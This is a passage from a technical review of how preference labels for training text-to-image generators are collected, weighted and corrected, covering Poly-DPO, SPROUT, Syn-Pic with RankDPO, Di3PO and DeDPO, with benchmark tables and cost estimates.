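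According to *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, two rounds of relabelling raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score from 0.57 to 0.82. This gain is partly circular because ImageReward was one of the models used to choose the clean pairs. MPS, Zhang and colleagues' reward model for several criteria, was not used in the selection, and its score rose from 13.04 to 13.51.

Relabelling has its own risk. Pham and colleagues point out that treating machine labels as human ones can pull a generator towards the labeller's preferences. Here the generator is the labeller, so any mistake it learned from the clean pairs can spread to the labels it gives the others.

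The other paper, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, keeps every pair and every vote but changes the weights. Its method, Poly-DPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

loss = −log p + α × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the user's choice, computed from the generator's margin, and α is unrelated to FiFA's α. The loss weights each pair's gradient by (1 − p) × (1 + αp), where ordinary DPO uses 1 − p.

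Ordinary DPO gives a weight of 0.9 to a pair on which the generator strongly disagrees with the label (p = 0.1) and 0.5 to a pair on which it is undecided (p = 0.5), so the suspect pair counts for more. With α = 8, the best value for Pick-a-Pic, the weights are 1.6 and 2.5, so the second pair counts for more. This reduces the relative influence of wrong labels without anyone having to identify them.

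GenEval gives a fair comparison of the two methods, because its object detector took no part in choosing or weighting the pairs. All the trained models in the table learned from Pick-a-Pic's second version:

| Training method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.556 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.430 | 0.580 |
| *Learning from Noisy Preferences* | 0.473 | 0.584 |
| Poly-DPO | 0.499 | 0.603 |

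With the same votes, Stable Diffusion 1.5's score rose by 0.007 under ordinary training and by 0.076 under Poly-DPO. A team that already has noisy votes should therefore probably try a better loss before buying more votes. The benefit for SDXL is smaller and less consistent. Its counting score fell from 0.491 with Diffusion-DPO to 0.463 with Poly-DPO. On T2I-CompBench++, another test of complex prompts, the relabelling method did worse than Diffusion-DPO in four of seven categories, including colour and texture.

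### A million pairs with one criterion each

Li and colleagues also built a new dataset, ViPO-Image-1M, to avoid conflicts from the start. It has 200,000 pairs for each of five criteria: aesthetics, match with the prompt, lettering, the human figure and composition. Each pair is labelled only on its group's criterion, so an image with perfect spelling can win a lettering pair even if its colours are dull. The model still trains on the dull colours, but the other groups contain pairs that counteract them.

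No person chose the preferred images. For lettering, text-recognition software looked for a pair with one correct and one incorrect image, and a VLM decided the remaining cases. Three VLMs voted on aesthetics and composition. For the match with the prompt, a VLM changed one to three details of a caption, such as the season or someone's clothing, and the same generator made one image from the original caption and one from the altered caption. The image from the original caption was preferred by construction, so this step needed no judge.

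Eighteen annotators checked only a sample, judging 40 image pairs per criterion and some videos from a companion dataset. On the images, the VLM labels matched the annotators' majority choice 84.0 percent of the time, and the average annotator matched it 74.9 percent of the time. But elsewhere the paper reports that, for images and videos together, the average annotator agreed with the majority 87.2 percent of the time and the VLM 81.2 percent. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it isn't certain that the VLM agreed with the majority more often than the average annotator did.

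The labels were best for aesthetics, at 95.0 percent, and the match with the prompt, at 92.5 percent. If each criterion had the same number of samples, the other three must average about 77.5 percent. The result for aesthetics is surprising, since VLMs are usually worse at judging beauty than at checking facts. The pairs may have been easy, because each compared an image from an existing dataset, made mostly with the older DALL-E 3, with one from the newer Seedream 3.0.

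Li and colleagues trained generators in two stages. They first fine-tuned each one to imitate the preferred images, then ran DPO on the pairs:

| Generator and test | Original | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, words spelled correctly | 43.8 percent | 58.9 percent | 70.0 percent |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
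| FLUX.1-dev, words spelled correctly | 48.8 percent | 21.3 percent | 68.6 percent |

Most of the GenEval gain came from training the generators to imitate images by stronger ones, before any training on preference pairs. The pairs mattered more for spelling, especially for FLUX.1-dev, whose spelling had become much worse after the imitation stage. Benchmark scores were not used to choose the labels, so the tests are not strictly circular, though text-reading software supplied many of the lettering labels. Li and colleagues evaluated the trained generators with benchmarks and GPT-4o, not human voters.

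On this dataset, Poly-DPO worked about equally well for any α between −1 and 1, so Li and colleagues used ordinary DPO. They take this result as evidence that the labels are clean and balanced. It may also mean that machine labels follow simple rules, which are easier to learn than people's tastes.

Licensing may prevent the Seedream 3.0 images from being released, so the public version uses images from FLUX.2-dev. With this version, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did almost as well as with the Seedream images, but FLUX.1-dev reached only 51.3 percent on spelling.

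### Choosing prompts before making images

FiFA discards pairs after the images have been generated and people have voted on them. A newer method selects before either step. Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026), in *SPROUT*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with online reinforcement learning, using GenEval's object detector as the reward. In each iteration, the generator made 24 images for each of 8 prompts. Generating and scoring them took 56 percent of the time. If all 24 images for a prompt are equally good or equally bad, the time spent on that prompt is wasted.

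SPROUT predicts from the text alone which prompts will be useful. After every iteration, it records how large a gradient each prompt's images produced. It then fits a simple regression that predicts this size from the prompt's embedding, and applies it to all 50,000 prompts in the pool. It goes through the prompts in random order and accepts each with a probability that depends on its predicted gradient size. Even the least promising prompt has a 10 percent chance, which keeps the selection varied. The whole procedure adds only 5 to 7 percent to the time per iteration.

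Training for 100 iterations on randomly chosen prompts raised the GenEval score from 0.426 to 0.470. SPROUT reached the same score in 44 percent of the iterations and finished at 0.483. The speed-up ranged from 1.2 to 2.6 times across the three runs. With SPROUT, the counting score fell from 0.37 before training to 0.34, while with random prompts it rose to 0.39.

Hu and colleagues tested for circularity by scoring the images with PickScore, HPSv2.1, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, none of which were used in training. SPROUT improved faster than random selection on all four. But when they doubled the number of prompts per iteration or trained for twice as long, its advantage on GenEval was no longer statistically clear.

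The experiments used no human votes, but the idea could also spare annotators from judging sets of equally good images. The measure of usefulness would need to change, though. Meituan's team skipped pairs with unusually large gradients because such pairs often have wrong labels, so a version of SPROUT for human votes might otherwise select the prompts on which people make the most mistakes.

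## Pairs labelled without people: Syn-Pic

Machines labelled a million pairs for ViPO-Image-1M, but people still checked a sample. Karthik and colleagues, mostly from the Technical University of Munich and Snap, left people out entirely when they built Syn-Pic. They described it in a 2024 preprint and published the work at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025. They took the prompts from Pick-a-Pic's second version, made new images for them and used existing scoring models to rank the results. They estimated that the whole dataset cost about $200.

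### Four generators and five scoring models

Four open generators made the images: SDXL, Stable Cascade, PixArt-Σ and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-Medium). Each made one image for each of 58,000 prompts, for a total of 232,000. Five models then scored every image. PickScore, ImageReward, MPS and HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2) predict which images people prefer, while VQAScore estimates how well an image fits its prompt.

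The five scores have different scales, so averaging them would give some models more influence than others. The software instead compares each image with the other three under each scoring model and counts how often it has the higher score. An image can win at most 15 comparisons, three under each of the five models:

share of wins = wins / 15

This share determines the image's rank. A narrow win counts as much as a clear one, so one model's very strong preference can't outweigh the other four.

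Karthik and colleagues don't report how often these rankings match human judgment. In the HPSv3 team's tests on images from a wide range of generators, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore each predicted 59 to 66 percent of human preferences. If five models were each right 65 percent of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 76 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the models were trained on similar data and are likely to share some mistakes.

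### Training on a ranking

Four ranked images form six pairs. Ordinary DPO would treat all six alike, but the order of the best and worst images is usually more certain than the order of two neighbours. RankDPO, the training method that Karthik and colleagues developed for Syn-Pic, therefore gives each pair a weight:

gain = 2^(share of wins) − 1

discount = log(1 + rank)

weight = (difference in gain) × (difference in 1/discount)

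The formula uses the absolute value of both differences. It comes from research on ranking methods, such as those in search engines, where a mistake at the top of the list matters more than one further down.

Suppose the four images for "four coins" win 12, 9, 6 and 3 comparisons. With a base-2 logarithm, the values are:

| Image | Wins | Share of wins | Gain | 1/discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.8 | 0.741 | 1.000 |
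| B | 9 | 0.6 | 0.516 | 0.631 |
| C | 6 | 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| D | 3 | 0.2 | 0.149 | 0.431 |

The weight for A and D is (0.741 − 0.149) × (1.000 − 0.431) = 0.337. For A and B it is 0.083, and for C and D only 0.012. The three pairs that include A have 85 percent of the total weight. Changing the base of the logarithm would multiply all the weights by the same factor.

The loss for a prompt is the sum over all six pairs of

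weight × −log σ(margin)

with the same margin as in Diffusion-DPO. If the generator has a margin of −0.6 on A and D, meaning that it favours the wrong image, the pair adds 0.35 to the loss. The same mistake on C and D adds 0.01.

These weights limit the damage from doubtful labels, since a pair of images with nearly equal win shares hardly affects training. They don't protect against a bias that all the scoring models share. If all five score glossy skin too highly, the glossiest portrait ranks first and its pairs get the largest weights.

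Training on the whole ranking also saves computation. The software computes eight denoising errors, one per image from each of the network's two copies, while training on six separate pairs would require 24.

The new loss improved the results much less than the new data did. On DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts, SDXL scored 74.65 before training, 78.84 after ordinary DPO on Syn-Pic and 79.26 after RankDPO. Most of the extra 0.42 points came from the gain weights, since DPO with only those weights added reached 79.15.

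Rankings can also come from people. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* combines users' votes on the same prompt into a ranked list and reports better results than DPO on separate pairs.

### What the generators gained

Karthik and colleagues trained SDXL and SD3-Medium with RankDPO:

| Test | SDXL before | SDXL after | SD3-Medium before | SD3-Medium after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
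| GenEval, overall | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| GenEval, position | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| DPG-Bench | 74.65 | 79.26 | 85.54 | 86.78 |
| Visual quality | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

None of these tests uses the five scoring models. The team also reports higher VQAScores, but that evidence is partly circular because they used VQAScore to help rank the training images.

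SD3-Medium's developers had already trained it with DPO on 3 million human preferences, according to Karthik and colleagues. Machine labels still improved its counting by nine points. It gained less than SDXL on long prompts, and its visual quality hardly changed. Karthik's team didn't train SD3-Medium on the same images with random labels, so some of its gain may come from the additional training rather than from the rankings.

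In a user study with 450 prompts from DPG-Bench, people preferred the RankDPO version of SDXL to the original 59.9 percent of the time, and to the version trained with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic's human votes 56.0 percent of the time. If each prompt received one vote, the margin of error is about 4.6 points, so the lead over the Diffusion-DPO version is real but small. The study didn't include SD3-Medium.

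It would be wrong to conclude from this that machines label images better than people do. Syn-Pic's images come mostly from newer generators than Pick-a-Pic's, so the two datasets differ in more than their labels. The next table compares versions of SDXL trained with ordinary DPO:

| Images | Labels | DPG-Bench | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Users' votes | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| Syn-Pic | Random | 75.66 | 0.74 |
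| Syn-Pic | HPSv2.1 alone | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| Syn-Pic | All five models | 78.84 | 0.81 |

The machine labels contain useful information, since they raised the DPG-Bench score by 4.2 points, while random labels raised it by only 1.0. Using five scoring models instead of one improved prompt following by 0.8 points but slightly lowered visual quality. The comparison doesn't include Syn-Pic's images with human labels, which would show how much performance a generator loses when machines replace people as labellers.

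The team also made a version of the dataset in which all four images came from SDXL with different seeds. After RankDPO on this version, SDXL scored 78.40 on DPG-Bench, almost as high as with images from four generators, but only 0.74 for visual quality. SDXL could apparently learn to follow prompts from its own better images, while most of the improvement in visual quality depended on images from other generators.

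### The cost comparison

Karthik and colleagues compare the costs of the two datasets as follows:

| | Pick-a-Pic, version 2 | Syn-Pic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| Images | 1,025,015 | 232,000 |
| Human comparisons | 959,000 | None |
| Cost of images | Not counted | $185.60 |
| Cost of labels | $47,950 | Under $20 |
| Total | $47,950 | Under $205.60 |

The $47,950 is an estimated price for Pick-a-Pic's free votes, at $0.05 each. Karthik and colleagues took the $0.05 rate from guidelines for paid evaluations. At $0.12, the price estimated earlier for a careful comparison, the total would be about $115,000.

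Syn-Pic has six pairs per prompt and 348,000 pairs in total, a little over a third of Pick-a-Pic's number of comparisons. One human vote on each of these pairs would cost $17,400 at $0.05 per vote, so machine labels are about 870 times cheaper for the same pairs. Because the datasets differ in size, this is a fairer measure than the ratio of the two totals, which is about 230.

The cost of the dataset depends on what a team pays for computing. Making and labelling the images took 10 A100 GPU-days, so the total of $205.60 works out to about $0.86 per GPU-hour. At $2 an hour, the dataset would cost $480, which is still 1 percent of $47,950.

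Training SDXL with RankDPO took another 6 GPU-days, or about $123 at the lower rate. The labels make up about 6 percent of the cost of data and training. If people were paid to vote and training took the 30 GPU-days of Diffusion-DPO, the labels would make up almost 99 percent. A team that uses machine labels saves more by making fewer images or shortening the training than by economizing on labels.

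Karthik and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o to judge all of Syn-Pic's images would cost over $450, more than twice what the rest of the dataset cost. The five scoring models used instead are small enough that each needs only a few hours on a single GPU.

### The human votes behind the machine labels

Four of the five scoring models (PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and MPS) were trained on human judgments. Their datasets contain about 4.3 million judgments in total, counting all three judgments per MPS pair. At $0.05 each, these would cost about $214,000, or a thousand times as much as Syn-Pic. This estimate is rough because some judgments came from ranking several images at once, which may cost less per pair.

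Syn-Pic therefore still relies on human judgments that were already paid for. It saves a lot of money, because the scoring models are free to download and each new dataset that uses them spreads the original expense further. But a team can't get labels this cheaply for a quality on which nobody has collected votes. Scoring models also go out of date, as datasets do.

The prompts came from people too. Karthik and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Pick-a-Pic's prompts limits the dataset's variety, and that the dataset covers only prompt following and visual quality, not safety.

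### The same budget for people and machines

A direct comparison would spend the same amount of money on human labelling as on machine labelling. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for language models in *Human or Synthetic?*. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarizing posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

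For the machine-labelled data, one language model wrote the conversations and posts, and two candidate responses to each. A larger model compared each pair of responses 32 times in random order, and the majority decided the label. Each example cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization. For human data, the team used existing datasets and assumed a price of $1.30 per example. At these prices, $400 buys 307 human-labelled examples or about 39,000 machine-labelled helpfulness examples.

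Models trained on machine-labelled data did well after $200 to $400, and spending more helped little or made them worse. One model, Olmo 3, won 87.6 percent of helpfulness comparisons against reference answers, but this fell to 79.4 percent when the budget rose to $1,000. The team suggests that the examples became repetitive because they all came from one small generator and one judge.

Human data hardly helped at these budgets. On helpfulness, it caught up only at $13,000, where it overtook the best machine-labelled result for two of the three models. Banerjee and colleagues call this budget roughly a hundred times larger, but it is 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which machine labels did well. They tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up at a lower budget.

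On summarization, human data never matched machine-labelled data. Llama 3.1 reached a win rate of 59 percent with $13,000 of human data and 72 percent with machine-labelled data. Qwen 2.5 initially fell from 41 percent before training to 20 percent with 230 human examples, and it needed about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover.

The quality of human data also varied widely. The best helpfulness dataset came from annotators with detailed guidelines. Another contained preferences inferred from Reddit comment scores, and training on it made all three models worse at some budgets, even after filtering.

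These results concern text and may not carry over to images, partly because of the price of labels. The $1.30 comes from a project in which people also had to write messages to a chatbot, while an image annotator only has to look and click. At $0.12 per comparison, 10,000 image pairs would cost $1,200 to label instead of $13,000, so human labels might become competitive at a much lower budget.

The evaluation may also favour machine-labelled data. A language model judged all the final responses, and it may share some biases with the model that labelled the training pairs. Banerjee and colleagues checked this judge against two of the researchers on 50 comparisons per task. Its judgments matched theirs 66 to 78 percent of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80 percent of the time on helpfulness and 60 percent on summarization. These results are reassuring, but people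 didn't compare the models trained on human data with those trained on machine-labelled data. As with Syn-Pic, the training examples also differed in content, not just in who labelled them.

### Pairs that need no judge

Some pairs need neither a person nor a scoring model to choose the preferred image, because the way a team makes the pair determines the label. *Di3PO* uses this approach to teach generators to spell. It makes each pair in four steps:

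1. Software takes a correctly spelled word, such as TASTE, and changes about a fifth of its letters, giving for example TASTN.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5, describes a background for the word.
3. Google's image generator Imagen 3 draws one wide picture with two panels. Both have the same background, but the left panel shows the correct word and the right panel the misspelled one.
4. Software cuts the picture in half. Gemini checks that the backgrounds match and the texts differ slightly, and the left half becomes the preferred image.

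The Diffusion-DPO loss subtracts the network's error on one image from its error on the other. If training adds the same noise to both images, the network makes almost the same errors on their shared background. These errors cancel, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the letters.

The experiments used only 300 training pairs and 2,000 new test prompts, with text-recognition software counting the spelling errors. SDXL made 72 errors per 100 words before training and 65 after. Training it on pairs with different backgrounds raised the number to 74, and training it to imitate only the preferred images left it at 72. SD3 improved from 68 errors to 58. These are clear gains from so few pairs, but both generators still misspelled more than half of their words.

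This method can teach a generator to correct an error that somebody can describe in advance and confine to one part of the image. It can't teach composition or lighting, because these are the same in both images. The artificial errors also have to resemble the generator's own, such as SDXL's tendency to repeat or drop letters. Some labels may be wrong, because Gemini's published instructions don't include the intended word, so a pair could pass with a misspelling in both panels.

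Another approach uses real photographs as the preferred images. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, argue that a vote between two generated images shows only which is better, and that even the winner may have distorted details or unnatural colours. They started from 25,096 professional photographs in HPDv3 and removed the less colourful ones. For each remaining photograph, software found the main subject and an old version of Stable Diffusion repainted it, usually badly. The repainted copy became the rejected image. The team then discarded pairs whose two images had nearly the same PickScore and, of the rest, kept the 512 whose photographs scored highest. Making the pairs took about 52 hours on one consumer GPU.

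Photographs look very different from a generator's usual output, so training had two stages. The generator first learned to make images more like the photographs and less like its own. It then trained on the 512 pairs with Diffusion-DPO. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with DeQA as a measure of technical image quality:

| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
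| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| First stage only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| 512 pairs only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| Both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |

The full method matched or beat training on 851,000 human-labelled pairs, but training on its pairs alone did not. The pairs mainly improved technical quality, while more of the gain in predicted preference came from the first stage. Two of the measures are partly circular, because PickScore was used to select the pairs and HPSv3 was trained on the dataset that supplied the photographs.

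A study with 18 people gives some independent support. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after training, and the majority favoured the trained version on 11 of 15 anime prompts and 11 of 15 concept-art prompts (73 percent each). The photographs don't seem to have harmed other styles. But with only 15 prompts per category, a generator that was no better would win at least 11 about 6 percent of the time.

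Photographs can teach a generator natural light, fine texture and undistorted subjects. They are less useful for teaching it to draw an imaginary creature or follow an unusual instruction, because no photograph shows the right answer. The method also depends on human judgment, since photographers chose what to shoot and the people who run photography sites chose what to display. When Chen and colleagues replaced the photographs with popular AI-generated images from the sharing site Civitai, the scores rose further, with HPSv3 reaching 8.67. People had already selected these images too, as they had the photographs.

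Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, applied a similar idea to images that annotators had already preferred. They started with 7,459 human-labelled pairs and made many slightly damaged copies of each preferred image, which looked worse but mostly kept its content. Two scoring models helped to select a varied set of these copies as additional rejected images, so one vote can produce many training pairs. These pairs give the generator more examples of how a good image can be damaged, but no new information about which of two undamaged images people would prefer.

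## A few human labels to correct many machine labels: DeDPO

Karthik and colleagues replaced human labels entirely in Syn-Pic. A team can instead have people label a small share of the pairs, let a VLM label the rest, and use the human labels to measure the VLM's errors. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *DeDPO*, short for debiased DPO. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of how many human labels a generator needs, because it changes the labels while keeping the images the same.

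### The setting

Each experiment uses 5,000 pairs, either from Pick-a-Pic's second version or from HPD v2. A random quarter of them, 1,250 pairs, keep their human labels. For the other 3,750, the team ignored the human labels and asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, which image was better. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL in four ways:

- ordinary DPO on the 1,250 human-labelled pairs alone
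- ordinary DPO on both sets, treating machine labels like human ones (naive mixing)
- DeDPO on both sets
- ordinary DPO on all 5,000 pairs with human labels, as the reference

At $0.12 per vote, the first three each cost $150 in human labels and the last costs $600. DeDPO also needs the VLM to label the 1,250 human-labelled pairs so that it can compare the two kinds of label.

### Errors that lean one way

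The VLM agreed with the human label on about 83 percent of the Pick-a-Pic pairs and 93 percent of the HPD v2 pairs. At 83 percent agreement, about 640 of the 3,750 machine labels contradict the human label.

Pham and colleagues found that, in these disagreements, the VLM favoured images that kept to the requested art style and made sense as a scene, while people favoured photorealistic images, even when these ignored part of the prompt. One prompt asked for a "beautiful painting" of an old coal miner, so the VLM's choice was arguably better and counts as an error only because it didn't match the user's. The team shows four examples but doesn't count how many disagreements fit this pattern.

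Random mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs, but each new batch of VLM labels repeats this bias. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *Doubly Robust Self-Training* using a simple average, adapted here with invented numbers. Suppose people prefer the more photorealistic image in 70 percent of pairs, while the VLM prefers it in 60 percent. Averaging 1,250 human labels with 3,750 machine labels gives 62.5 percent. With 98,750 machine labels, the average falls to 60.1 percent, so the larger dataset gives a worse estimate. The naive mixing in *DeDPO* is somewhat better because it averages each set separately and weights the two equally, which would give 65 percent with any number of machine labels.

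The VLM's bias can be corrected by measuring it on the 1,250 pairs that also have human labels. On those pairs, the VLM's figure is 10 points too low. Adding 10 points to its figure for the whole dataset gives the correct answer, 70 percent.

### The corrected loss

DeDPO applies the same correction to the training loss. Call the two images A and B, and let the label be 1 if A is preferred and 0 if B is. A machine label can lie in between, so 0.8 means that the VLM gives A an 80 percent chance. The generator's own probability for A, p, comes from its Diffusion-DPO margin. The loss for one pair is

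L(label) = −label × log p − (1 − label) × log(1 − p)

With a label of 1, this is the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss. The corrected loss has two parts:

corrected loss = average of L(machine label) over all pairs + average of [L(human label) − L(machine label)] over the human-labelled pairs

The first part uses machine labels for every pair, including the human-labelled ones. The second part applies only to the human-labelled pairs, where it adds the human-label loss and subtracts the machine-label loss.

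To see why this works, let H be the loss that the team would get on average with human labels on every pair, and M the loss with machine labels on every pair. The first part is M on average. If people labelled a random sample, the second part is H − M on average. The sum is

M + (H − M) = H

The expected loss is therefore the same as if people had labelled every pair, however inaccurate the VLM is. If the VLM is always right, the bracketed term is zero and the generator trains on all 5,000 pairs as it would with human labels.

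The argument fails if the human-labelled pairs aren't a random sample. Suppose a team saves money by sending people only the pairs on which the VLM is unsure. The VLM makes more mistakes on those pairs, so the bracket measures errors that don't represent the whole dataset. A team can correct for this by weighting each human-labelled pair by one divided by its chance of selection. If people see half of the uncertain pairs and a tenth of the others, the weights are 2 and 10. Every pair must have some chance of selection, since nothing can correct the errors on a group of pairs that people never see. Pham and colleagues found little benefit from varying the weights and chose the human-labelled pairs at random.

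### One corrected pair

The loss is linear in the label, so for a human-labelled pair the three terms merge into one loss with a new target:

target = machine label + weight × (human label − machine label)

The weight is the total number of pairs divided by the number with human labels, here 5,000 / 1,250 = 4. Suppose the VLM gives image A an 80 percent chance, but the user picked B. The machine label is 0.8 and the human label is 0, so

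target = 0.8 + 4 × (0 − 0.8) = −2.4

A probability can't be negative, so the generator never reaches this target. The number makes more sense as a push. The gradient for a pair is p minus the target, and p is 0.5 at the start of training:

| Label used | Target | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Machine label only | 0.8 | 0.3 towards A |
| Human label only | 0 | 0.5 towards B |
| DeDPO with a weight of 2 | −0.8 | 1.3 towards B |
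| DeDPO with a weight of 4 | −2.4 | 2.9 towards B |

The extra push towards B makes up for similar pairs where the VLM made the same mistake and no human corrected it. When the two labels agree exactly, the target stays at that label.

In practice, the team used a weight of 2, because people have labelled half of the pairs in each training batch instead of a quarter. The smaller weight doesn't weaken the correction overall, since each human-labelled pair comes up three times as often as a machine-labelled one.

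Large targets are risky. A pair with a target of −0.8 pushes the generator towards B with a force of at least 0.8, even after the generator's predicted probability that B wins is close to 1. Only other pairs can counter this push, and a network that memorizes individual pairs could lower its loss without limit. Each human-labelled pair also appears about 50 times when Stable Diffusion 1.5 is trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs. The method treats every human label as correct, so it amplifies careless clicks as much as careful ones.

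### How much a machine label is worth

The correction removes the lean but adds some random error, because 1,250 pairs give only an estimate of how far the VLM leans. In the photorealism example, if the VLM disagrees with people on 17 percent of pairs and leans by 10 points, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.17 points, compared with 1.30 for the 1,250 human labels alone and 0.65 for 5,000 human labels. The 3,750 machine labels therefore add as much precision as about 270 extra human labels, and even an unlimited number would add only as much as about 390.

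A more accurate VLM makes the machine labels much more useful. If its labels differ from people's on 7 percent of pairs and have a bias of 4 points, the same 3,750 machine labels are worth about 1,280 human ones.

Training a generator is more complicated than estimating an average, but Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for corrected losses in general. When the machine labels are perfect, the error shrinks as the total number of pairs grows. Otherwise, their bound depends on the number of human labels. By this reasoning, 1,250 human labels combined with a VLM with 83 percent agreement should be much less effective than 5,000 human labels.

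### Results on two generators

The measured results were much closer than that. The table gives PickScores on PartiPrompts from the first version of the paper, published in February 2026:

| Training labels | SD 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | SD 1.5, HPD v2 | SDXL, HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, naive mixing | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
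| The same labels with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On the Pick-a-Pic pairs, DeDPO matched training on 5,000 human labels, while naive mixing did no better than training on the 1,250 human labels alone for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only slightly better for SDXL. HPD v2 is a poor test of either method because quadrupling the human labels there didn't change the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and added only 0.05 for SDXL, which left little room for machine labels to help. Naive mixing scored slightly higher than DeDPO there for Stable Diffusion 1.5, although DeDPO leads in the revised version of the paper, which averages 15 runs.

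The differences are small. On the Pick-a-Pic pairs, DeDPO's PickScore was 0.20 higher than naive mixing's, which corresponds to a predicted 55 percent chance that a user would choose the DeDPO image. DeDPO's scores varied by only about 0.01 across 15 random seeds, but the seeds seem to have changed the test images and not the training. DeDPO's score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell slightly, to 21.85, when half of the pairs had human labels instead of a quarter. Gaps of a few hundredths are therefore probably weak evidence of how well two labelling plans work.

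The revised version adds a measure that played no part in choosing the pairs. For each prompt, ImageReward scores the images from all the trained models, and the team counts how often each model comes first. Pham and colleagues then calculate how much of the gap between naive mixing and all-human training DeDPO closed:

| Pairs and generator | Gap closed, PickScore | Gap closed, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
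| Pick-a-Pic, SD 1.5 | 100 percent | 39 percent |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | 96 percent | 91 percent |
| HPD v2, SD 1.5 | No gap to close | 90 percent |
| HPD v2, SDXL | 100 percent | 82 percent |

DeDPO did worst on this measure in the setting where human labels could help most. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, 1,250 human labels are enough by one measure but not by the other.

### What people and an AI judge preferred

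In the human evaluation, people preferred DeDPO's images to those from naive mixing on visual quality 57.3 percent of the time, close to what the PickScore gap predicts. But overall, they preferred images from all-human training over DeDPO's in 54.0 percent of comparisons. Using a quarter of the human labels therefore seems to have reduced quality slightly in a way PickScore didn't detect. Both preferences are modest, and it takes about 180 independent judgments to tell 57.3 percent from an even split and about 600 to tell 54.0 percent.

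An AI judge had rated DeDPO much more favourably. In the February version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared SDXL images for 200 prompts. It chose DeDPO over naive mixing 76 to 78 percent of the time on general preference and visual appeal. It also chose DeDPO over all-human training about 57 percent of the time and the reverse 27 to 31 percent, with the rest ties. Human raters instead preferred all-human training. Shared biases between Gemini and the VLM that labelled the pairs may explain the difference, but they should have helped naive mixing even more, and Gemini rated naive mixing far below DeDPO.

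### When the labeller is no better than a coin toss

The team also replaced Qwen2.5-VL with weaker labellers. CLIP agreed with people on only about half of the Pick-a-Pic pairs. In another version, the generator labelled the pairs itself, using its own margins. The table gives PickScores for both generators on the Pick-a-Pic pairs:

| Source of machine labels | SD 1.5, naive mixing | SD 1.5, DeDPO | SDXL, naive mixing | SDXL, DeDPO |
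|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21.46 | 21.90 | 22.50 | 22.57 |
| The generator itself | 21.79 | 21.84 | 22.60 | 22.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.71 | 21.91 | 22.61 | 22.83 |

The SDXL results fit the theory. CLIP's labels contain almost no information, and DeDPO scored 22.57 with them, the same as training on the 1,250 human labels alone. Naive mixing got worse when the CLIP labels were added.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeDPO scored almost the same with CLIP's labels as with the VLM's, and 0.14 more than with human labels alone. This is harder to explain, because a generator can't learn what people like from labels that are right half the time. Something else must have raised the score. The stronger updates from human-labelled pairs may have made training more effective, or the generator may have benefited from seeing more images. So some of DeDPO's gain on this generator probably didn't come from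 the information in the VLM's labels.

The February version reports that the VLM agrees with human labels about 80 percent of the time, so the team made a comparison set by flipping 20 percent of the human labels at random. Naive mixing scored 21.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with these labels, lower than the 21.71 it scored with the VLM's labels, although errors were about equally common. The VLM's mistakes may fall mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label matters less, while random flips affect clear pairs just as often. DeDPO scored 21.72 with the flipped labels, better than naive mixing but slightly worse than the 21.76 from 1,250 human labels alone, so the correction doesn't guarantee that extra labels are harmless. Pham and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they note that estimating the correction can add random error.

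DeDPO also beat three earlier methods for noisy labels in this test, the best of which scored 21.64 with the VLM's labels. These methods either assume that errors are random or guard against the worst case, and they don't use trusted human labels to find out what the errors are. For language models, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also corrects machine labels with human ones and reports better results than simple mixtures of the two.

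### More pairs didn't help

If machine labels can replace human ones, a team should be able to keep its 1,250 human labels and improve the generator by adding more machine labels. The team tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5:

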